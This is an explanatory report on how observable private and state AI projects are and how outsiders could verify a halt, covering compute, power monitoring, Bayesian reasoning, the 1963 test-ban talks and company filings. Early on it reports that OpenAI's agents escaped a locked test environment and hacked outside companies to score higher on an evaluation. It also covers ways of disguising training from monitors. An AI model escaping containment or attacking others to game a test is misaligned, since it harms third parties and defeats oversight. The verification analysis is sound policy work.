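# Observability of private frontier AI efforts compared with state-run AI programs

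## What is being watched: company projects, state programs and proposals to stop

A frontier AI project tries to build artificial intelligence systems that match or exceed the most capable ones that exist. In late 2026, most of the known projects belong to companies, mainly in the United States and China. Governments also build and buy AI, some of it in secret. If a company or government promises to stop some part of this work, others have to judge whether it has kept the promise, often without access to its buildings or computers. They rely on traces, which are anything a project leaves that an outsider can record, such as a company filing, a purchase of chips, a new building or a product. Observability is how well an outsider can infer from those traces what a project is doing.

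A company has to share some information with the investors, suppliers, customers and recruits it needs. A state program, meaning an AI project that a government funds, directs and houses, can be paid for from a secret budget and located on a military base. A rival that cannot see into such a program may be unwilling to hold back its own work, whatever the other side has promised.

### What a frontier project consumes

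An AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called parameters. To train a model, engineers start with random parameters, have the model predict pieces of text, code or images, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters after each batch of errors. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Training and inference both need compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips, and can largely use the same chips in the same buildings.

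As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two per parameter for every token the model handles. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁶, operations. Analysts usually compare hardware with the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". One H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so 100,000 of them would need nearly three months to train this model.

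Those 100,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts. With the surrounding servers, networking and cooling, the total would be about 150 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 125,000 American homes. The chips would cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion at the $25,000 to $30,000 that buyers commonly paid for an H100 in 2024. The model in this example is invented, and developers publish little about the real ones. Newer chips do more work per watt, and a final training run accounts for only part of the compute a developer uses, since researchers also use a great deal on experiments.

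Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to favor what scored well. The chips perform inference to generate the attempts, even though the purpose is training. Someone who knew only that a data center was running models would struggle to tell whether it was serving customers or generating attempts for training.

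Of these inputs, chips get the most attention from people who want to control AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic has also described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models. The company competes with Chinese developers and favors export controls, so it has a stake in this ranking. But the idea also has supporters outside Anthropic, who call it "compute governance", and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account of the US–China contest, identifies it as one of two main sources of current American chip controls.

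Skilled people are harder to count and may come to matter less. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put the full automation of AI research and development at around 2028. IFP finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of this work, but much weaker evidence so far that this is speeding up progress in general. Even partial automation would make projects harder to observe, because a project with fewer staff posts fewer job advertisements and has fewer people who might resign and talk.

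### Who runs the projects

The American projects belong mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Private" here means not owned by the state. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, so they must publish audited accounts. Younger laboratories that raise money from a few investors have to disclose much less to the public.

China's leading developers are also companies, including Alibaba, a listed internet group, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Their ties to the state vary, and outsiders disagree about how much those ties matter. Anthropic treats Chinese laboratories as subject to the Communist Party's jurisdiction, which is hard to dispute as a description of the law. But the government's power to compel a laboratory doesn't mean that officials choose what it trains, and it is difficult to tell from abroad whether they do.

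Least is known about government programs. Armed forces and intelligence agencies in several countries use AI and fund research on it, but how much large-scale training they do themselves is not public. The lack of public evidence for a large secret program is weak evidence that none exists, since the people running one would try to hide it.

### From a listed company to a secret military program

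Projects fall on a scale from a company with public shareholders to a secret military program, with several kinds of project in between.

| Kind of project | Who owns and directs it | What outsiders can usually see | Where the computing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Shareholders and managers | Audited accounts, products, some research | Its own data centers and rented ones |
| Privately held laboratory | Founders and investors | Products and reports on released models | Often rented data centers |
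| Firm with state ties | Private owners, with some state investment or influence | Products and some filings, but little about official direction | Commercial sites at home or abroad |
| Open state institute | A government | Published models and papers | Public or commercial sites |
| Company under a classified contract | The company owns the technology and a government sets the task | Perhaps the existence of the contract | Secure government sites or separate commercial ones |
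| Secret military program | A government | Only what escapes its security measures | Military sites, or civilian ones under cover |

The scale treats ownership, secrecy and location as one thing, though they can vary separately. The government of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute, yet the institute has released its Falcon models for anyone to download and trained one of the best known on Amazon's commercial cloud. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, serves the American nuclear weapons program. Its existence, location and speed are public, but much of its work is classified. A private company can also keep a model entirely to itself for months in a building whose address is public. An observer can therefore infer less from state ownership than one might expect, and answering a question such as "can we see the Chinese program?"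 requires asking separately what is visible about the owner, the site and the work.

A covert project is one that its operators hide from those to whom they promised a halt. A military program unknown to the public isn't covert in this sense if the other party to an agreement has full knowledge of it. A company that told the public it had stopped, then carried on in a rented data center, would be running a covert project without any state involvement.

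### Why confidence in a halt became a practical question in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the idea of stopping or slowing AI came mostly from outside the industry. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode had forced the company to pause its model training, and that it might become necessary to "pace the rate of AI development".

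A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the number above 1,200 a day later, and IFP later put it above 1,300. The signatories wrote that companies were close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun human control, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

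The letter asked for the means to slow AI development but did not propose using them, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The article also notes that the signatories disagree among themselves. OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms, saying that AI might at some point accelerate the development of frontier models so much that the world would need to pace its advance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted OpenAI's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

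The letter's signatories wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline. Each developer may prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race, and still do better by racing, whatever the others choose. A developer might agree to slow down if its rivals do too, but that condition is of little use if it can't tell whether they have. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic on the difficulty: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company added that whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead.

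In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic had the agents been more capable. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that someone independent could check what they were doing. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
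- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

Altman and Musk both responded favorably, as Karpf (2026) noted in a critical essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf objected that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning the race. That objection counts against relying on any developer's own word about a slowdown. Amodei's first step partly answers it, but works only where the developer grants access. It is very hard to imagine a foreign military laboratory accepting an embedded evaluator, as a company in San Francisco easily might.

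At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Measures like these could make American companies easier to watch, but they do not do the same for state programs or Chinese laboratories.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely. If better observability let the United States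 reliably see that China had stopped, the first argument would be much weaker, but anyone who accepts the other two would still have reasons to continue.

None of these proposals is for a complete stop, but IFP's version of pacing would involve partial ones. IFP suggests naming the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies that cross a threshold to move chips and staff to other work, such as inference, new applications or safety research. A company that complied would halt one specified activity, but its data centers might stay as busy as before. A ban on new data centers, a recent proposal that IFP considers draconian, would be far easier to check from outside, but it would also hold back uses of AI that have nothing to do with the risk.

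During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House gave nearly identical accounts, except that the American side now calls the technology "super intelligence". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel carries only what a government chooses to report and gives the other government no independent way to check it.

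Within a week of the summit, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could honor it in full while training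 ever larger models. IFP has urged Washington to use the new dialogue to prepare verification, meaning agreed methods of checking compliance in which the party being checked cooperates. Neither government has yet published any such arrangement.

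## What counts as stopping, and how evidence should change confidence

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in the summer and early autumn of 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the company had twice "halted development of its models". OpenAI's own account of the summer pause, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was narrower, describing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold after that, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. So did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). A reported halt therefore means little unless the report names the activity that stopped. Proposals to slow AI mostly concern four activities: large training runs,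 automated AI research, the release of models and the construction of new capacity.

A developer that starts no new large training runs can still do nearly everything else. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within weeks of holding back its largest run. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

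Stopping automated research means that AI agents no longer design and run the experiments that lead to better models. A company could do this while its engineers trained a larger model by a method they already knew. OpenAI's September pause is the closest real case, but an imperfect one. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it paused training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Without tools, those models could not work as research agents, but OpenAI also stopped training them, and its statement did not rule out research by weaker models. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

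A company can also delay a model's release while continuing to develop it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported such a delay. Eleven days later, OpenAI said that some Astra training and evaluation met its new security rules, while many other workloads were still on hold. A customer waiting for the model could not have told this partial pause from a complete stop.

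If construction halted, existing chips would keep running. A developer with 100,000 H100s could train the trillion-parameter model described earlier about four times a year without adding a building.

Ending all large training runs would not stop AI capabilities from improving. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by using more compute at inference, and that better algorithms can produce a stronger model from a training run that stays under an agreed size limit. Daley still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring, because they are fairly visible industrial events and leave evidence before the model is finished.

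### Whether a site exists, whether it is running and what it is doing

To catch forbidden training at a hidden data center, outsiders must find the site, see that it is running and work out what its chips are doing. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the next.

Chip records help find sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Its authors think a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out a hidden one with full confidence.

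Electricity use can reveal that a site is running, but a large load does not prove that the site is used for AI, let alone for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other underground structures.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) distinguishes training from other work by applying a statistical test to a data center's power record. An observer can check the test at any moment without raising the rate of false alarms. It caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute to get the same result. The test is useful only to someone who has already found the site and obtained its power record.

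These chances multiply. Suppose outsiders have a 40% chance of finding a hidden site and a 90% chance of telling that a site they have found is running (both numbers are invented). If they then recognize training six times in seven, the detection probability is 0.4 × 0.9 × 6/7, or about 31%. Even if every test after finding the site were perfect, the probability would be only 40%.

### Bayes' rule

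Bayes' rule describes how much an observer's confidence in a halt should rise when no warning sign appears. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability they assigned to a halt before looking. They then estimate how likely the evidence would be if the halt were real and how likely it would be if the work had continued. The evidence should change their confidence only to the extent that these two likelihoods differ.

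Let H mean that the rival has halted the named activity, C that it has continued, and N that the observer has noticed no warning sign. The probability of a halt, given no warning sign, is:

P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) / [P(N | H) × P(H) + P(N | C) × P(C)]

In a hypothetical group of 200 rivals, 100 have halted and 100 have not, so the prior probability that any one of them has halted is 50%. We assume for now that a real halt never sets off an alarm. If all 200 are visible companies whose continued work outsiders would notice 90% of the time, ten of the 100 still working will escape notice. The observer then sees no warning sign from 110 rivals, 100 of which have halted, so confidence that any one of these 110 has halted rises to 100/110, or about 91%. If all 200 are hidden programs whose continued work outsiders would notice only 30% of the time, 70 will escape notice, and confidence rises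 only to 100/170, or about 59%.

Observers can also raise false alarms. A halted project may keep its data centers busy serving customers, and someone may mistake that activity for training. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, ten of the 100 rivals that really stopped would set off an alarm and 90 would not. If no warning sign appears, confidence that a rival has stopped becomes 90/100 for the visible companies and 90/160 for the hidden programs.

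| | Visible company | Hidden program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing continued work | 90% | 30% |
| Confidence in a halt after no warning sign, without false alarms | 91% | 59% |
| The same, with 10% false alarms | 90% | 56% |
| Confidence in a halt after a warning sign, with 10% false alarms | 10% | 25% |

False alarms barely change what an observer should conclude when no sign appears, but they matter much more when one does. If false alarms never happened, a single sign would prove that work had continued. Because they do happen, there is still a one-in-four chance that a hidden program that set off an alarm had stopped.

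An observer can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but will then usually miss more violations. During the Cold War, American officials wanted verification systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system could be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

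When detection is weak, an observer's conclusion depends heavily on the prior. In the hidden case without false alarms, an observer who starts out 20% confident that the rival has stopped ends at only 26%, and one who starts at 80% ends at 85%. They still disagree, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

A rival's visibility can also affect whether it complies. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides possible treaty partners into violators, compliers and "deterrables", who comply if the threat of detection is serious enough. If a rival may be deterrable, a high probability of detection is a reason to expect compliance before any evidence arrives. The 50% prior used above for both kinds of rival may therefore overstate the chance that the hidden program is complying.

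### Evidence with a common cause, and evidence made to reassure

Observers can make up for weak detection by checking several kinds of trace. If each has a 30% chance of exposing continued work, independently of the others, then six or seven together do about as well as a single trace with a 90% chance. But independence is hard to achieve. For example, a hidden site with its own generator would be missing from both the grid operator's load data and the power company's bills. An observer who counted these as two independent clean results would put the chance of a halt at 67%, when it should still be 59%.

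News reports can mislead in the same way. The Associated Press, IANS and the Beijing newspaper all reported OpenAI's September pause, but they relied on the company's statements that training had stopped. Their agreement makes it nearly certain that OpenAI announced a pause, but adds almost no evidence that it carried one out. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training was under way again, also based on information from OpenAI.

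The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first trace misses the work by the chance that the second misses it, given that the first has. Sometimes the correction is small. In *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, a study of nuclear safeguards, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic worked out exact formulas for two statistically dependent checks for missing material. They applied the formulas to a realistic case and found that they could ignore the correlation with little loss of accuracy. But they could say so only because they had modeled how the two checks were related, which is much harder for a program whose existence is in doubt.

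Deliberate deception is a harder problem, because a deceiver can choose what observers see. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, calls this "spoofing" and advises assuming that anyone with enough will and resources can do it. A rival that wants others to relax might announce a halt, move well-known researchers to safety work and let visitors tour an idle data center while training continued elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, these signs are reassuring only to the extent that a rival that had really stopped would be more likely to produce them than one that was pretending. An announcement is very easy to fake, so on its own it should hardly change anyone's mind. Fewer projects could afford the disguise that needed 93% more compute, so evidence that would take such a disguise to fake should count for more.

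Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, whose standard was that a verification system should reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Under this standard, verification can be useful even if it misses some cheating, but the standard doesn't specify how high the probability of detection must be. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls the detection goal "largely a political decision", which should depend on how a potential evader weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of being caught.

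### The dispute over inspections in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this decision when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reports that in 1958 experts from both sides estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look like a deep five-kiloton test. The West wanted the right to inspect the sites of some of these events each year, but the Soviet Union suspected the inspectors would be spies.

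The numbers offered changed several times. Those below come from a chronology in Time, President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and a joint letter by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

| Date | Inspections a year sought by the West | Inspections a year offered by the Soviet Union |
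|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 and January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February to April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Khrushchev seems to have believed that an American negotiator had hinted at accepting two to four on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten.

Daley writes that neither the final Soviet figure of three inspections nor the final American figure of seven came from a technical expert, and that each expressed a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. That is right about the Soviet figure, since Khrushchev told Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering a quota only to get an agreement. The American figure had more science behind it. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*,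 explain that Washington got its earlier figure of 20 by proposing to sample 20% of unidentified events. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), by February 1963 the chief American disarmament official, William Foster, expected only 40 or 50 such events a year, a fifth of which is eight to ten. But there was no seismological reason why a fifth was enough, and Foster himself would have settled for six inspections when official policy was ten.

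Senior officials who had seen much the same evidence disagreed about the remaining risk. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, accepted an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year and judged that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, argued that with careful planning the Soviets could carry out a useful series of tests without danger of detection.

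To estimate how much doubt either quota would have left, suppose that five of 60 suspicious events were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random and always recognized a test when they reached one. Three inspections would have had a 23% chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have had a 47% chance. For someone who began 50% confident that the Soviets were complying, a year with no discovery would have raised that confidence to 57% with three inspections and 66% with seven. Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites, and Foster thought intelligence might explain as many as half of the unidentified events.

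Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, and his science adviser, Wiesner, looked for a way around the deadlock. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner noted that nearly three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested keeping Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles only. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections that could be used anywhere.

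But Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness, a reason for refusing them that had nothing to do with earthquakes. In July he withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered. The treaty the three governments signed on August 5, 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where the governments could do without inspections, and left underground testing legal.

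## Financial, commercial and legal records that companies leave

Suppose an AI company announces that it has stopped all large training runs but will keep selling its existing models. It would still rent data centers, employ researchers and serve customers, so many of its records would look the same whether or not the training had stopped.

The table assumes a halt of that kind. Its last column shows when an honest halt would first be likely to change each record.

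| Record | Who must produce it | When it arrives | What it shows | When an honest halt would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly accounts | Listed companies | Up to about six weeks after the quarter ends | Revenue, costs, future commitments | After a quarter, if research spending falls |
| Notices of major events | Listed companies | Within four business days | Among other things, the end of some major contracts | Within a month, if the company cancels one |
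| Chip and cloud suppliers' accounts | Listed suppliers | Three to six weeks after the quarter ends | Total sales, with few customers named | Within a year, if many developers cut their orders |
| Customs records of chip shipments | Importers and carriers | Days to weeks after arrival | Some sea cargo | Within a year, if orders fall |
| Power contracts | Utilities, where a regulator must approve the contract | Often years before the power flows | Planned capacity | Probably not within a year |
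| Building and air-quality permits | Builders and site operators | Usually before work starts | Size of the site, number of generators | Probably not within a year |
| Job advertisements | Nobody | The same day | Skills the company wants | Within a month, but the company can fake the change |
| Layoff notices and visa applications | Employers | 60 days before a mass layoff; quarterly for visa data | Staff cuts, some foreign hires | Within a quarter, if the company cuts staff |
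| Reports under California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | At each release; about every three months for internal risks | Safety plans, risk assessments, incidents | Perhaps within a quarter, in reports that only the state sees |
| Reports under New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours for incidents | Safety plans, incidents | Probably not within a year |
| Notices under the EU AI Act | Companies that sell models in the EU | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross a size threshold | A large new model | Within a quarter, in notices to the European Commission |

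If the company had instead promised to stop building data centers, permits and power contracts would be much more useful, because new applications should stop almost at once.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's initial public offering shows how much a company can disclose and how long that can take. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed nearly five months later, on October 26, and its accounts ran only to June 30. Some readers accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it more likely that Anthropic couldn't prepare full statements in the 26 days since the quarter ended.

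The figures came a week later. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion, up about 77%.

If Anthropic had stopped large training runs on July 1, this filing, four months later, would have been the first to cover a full quarter of the halt. It might still not have revealed the halt, because customers were using far more compute and Anthropic was paying higher prices for it, which could easily have outweighed any saving from training. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as blaming the loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching donations and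 on $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

Future bills depend even less on what the chips do. The November 2 filing listed about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. A further amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Spread evenly, the 12-month amount comes to about $17.7 billion a quarter, nearly 80% more than the third-quarter compute bill. Anthropic owes at least $276 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean explains.

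A company with bills like these can't afford to leave its chips idle. Anthropic is committed to paying for the compute, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes this mismatch as a serious risk if business conditions change. After a halt, the company would have a strong reason to fill the spare capacity with customers' work.

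Some contracts let a company give up computing capacity that it could have kept. Anthropic, for example, can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered. Because capacity is scarce, cancelling it would be better evidence of a long halt than any announcement. But the absence of a cancellation would prove little, since a company that had halted might still want the capacity for inference.

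In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Meeting it would mean that AI had sped up the company's research enough to trigger extra safety rules. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so this statement deserves more weight than a similar line in a press release. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. If Anthropic stopped automated research, it would probably have to revise these passages in its next quarterly report, so a change in wording might reveal a halt before the figures changed.

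Anthropic's shares began trading in November after a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company must now publish accounts regularly.

### From spending to a rough amount of compute

An outsider can turn a compute bill into an estimate of how many chips it paid for:

H100-equivalents = spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent per hour × hours in the period)

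The research group Epoch AI uses this method, among others, to estimate what the leading developers have. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes prices of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour for Anthropic in 2024 and $1.20 to $1.50 for large long-term contracts that Meta signed in 2025.

The third quarter had 2,208 hours. To apply the formula to Anthropic's $9.86 billion bill, we have to make several assumptions:

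- The $5 billion of short-term compute is part of the $9.86 billion, which leaves $4.86 billion under long-term contracts.
- Long-term compute cost $1.20 to $2 an hour, in line with Epoch AI's ranges.
- Short-term compute cost $2 to $4 an hour. This is a guess, because Anthropic disclosed only that it costs significantly more.
- Between 80% and 100% of the bill paid for chip time, and the rest for such things as storage and networking.
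- Anthropic paid for the same number of chips throughout the quarter.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bill that paid for chip time | 80% | 100% |
| Long-term price per hour | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Short-term price per hour | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Long-term H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 1.83 million |
| Short-term H100-equivalents | 0.45 million | 1.13 million |
| Total | 1.3 million | 3.0 million |

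Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on an estimate of its data centers' power capacity. For OpenAI, Epoch AI made separate estimates from spending and from power capacity. These were close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million respectively, but for the end of 2024 the spending estimate was about a third higher than the power estimate.

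This calculation can't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, because an hour of chip time costs the same either way. It couldn't even show that a large training run had stopped. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier, 1.3 to 3 million H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations in a quarter. The trillion-parameter training run described earlier needs 3 × 10²⁶, or 3% to 7% of that. Even if Anthropic had canceled such a run and returned the chips, the saving would have been too small to notice in a bill that rose by 77%.

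Company accounts can narrow this down a little, because they separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Even if all of that was compute, at least $6.5 billion, or 73%, went to something else, presumably for the most part research. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That can't be right if the total was $8.945 billion, and is probably the whole research budget.)

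A sharp fall in that 73% would be evidence that Anthropic was doing less research, but it would not show which kind of research the company had cut. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research compute spending at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A company could therefore stop its final training runs and still spend most of its research compute budget, or cut back on experiments while secretly continuing its final training runs.

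### Listed companies that disclose less than a startup

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are listed on the stock market and have published audited accounts for years. Outsiders still know less about their frontier AI projects than about Anthropic's, because the projects sit inside much larger businesses. Alphabet reports a cost called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Most of it seems to have gone to AI research, but it also includes legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used between a third and two thirds of Google's AI compute. For Meta's laboratory the range was 33% to 80%, an estimate Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". If either laboratory stopped training, its parent could move the chips to advertising or search without any visible change in its accounts.

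OpenAI has no public accounts of this kind. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had submitted a confidential draft prospectus but had not decided when to list. Still, OpenAI has chosen to publish some important numbers. It disclosed its data centers' power capacity at the end of each year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Because such disclosures are voluntary, the company could stop making them when outsiders most want the information.

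Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, analysts relied on leaks and rivals' claims. Epoch AI took its breakdown of the company's spending from press reports and could not separate staff pay from other costs. Its estimate of Anthropic's power capacity came from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic had reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Differences in chips, prices and timing may explain the gap, but these estimates depend heavily on a few uncertain numbers.

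### What suppliers know and publish

A developer that publishes nothing still has to buy compute, often from listed companies. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, usually within about four weeks of the quarter's end. It discloses when a single customer accounts for a large share of revenue, but identifies that customer only by a letter. In its report of August 2025, two direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of the quarter's revenue. Direct customers are often manufacturers that build the chips into servers, so readers might not have learned who would use the chips even if Nvidia had named these customers.

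Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 revealed a little more. It mentioned an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that had contributed a "meaningful" amount of revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. But the passage gave no figure, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI was renting more or less than before.

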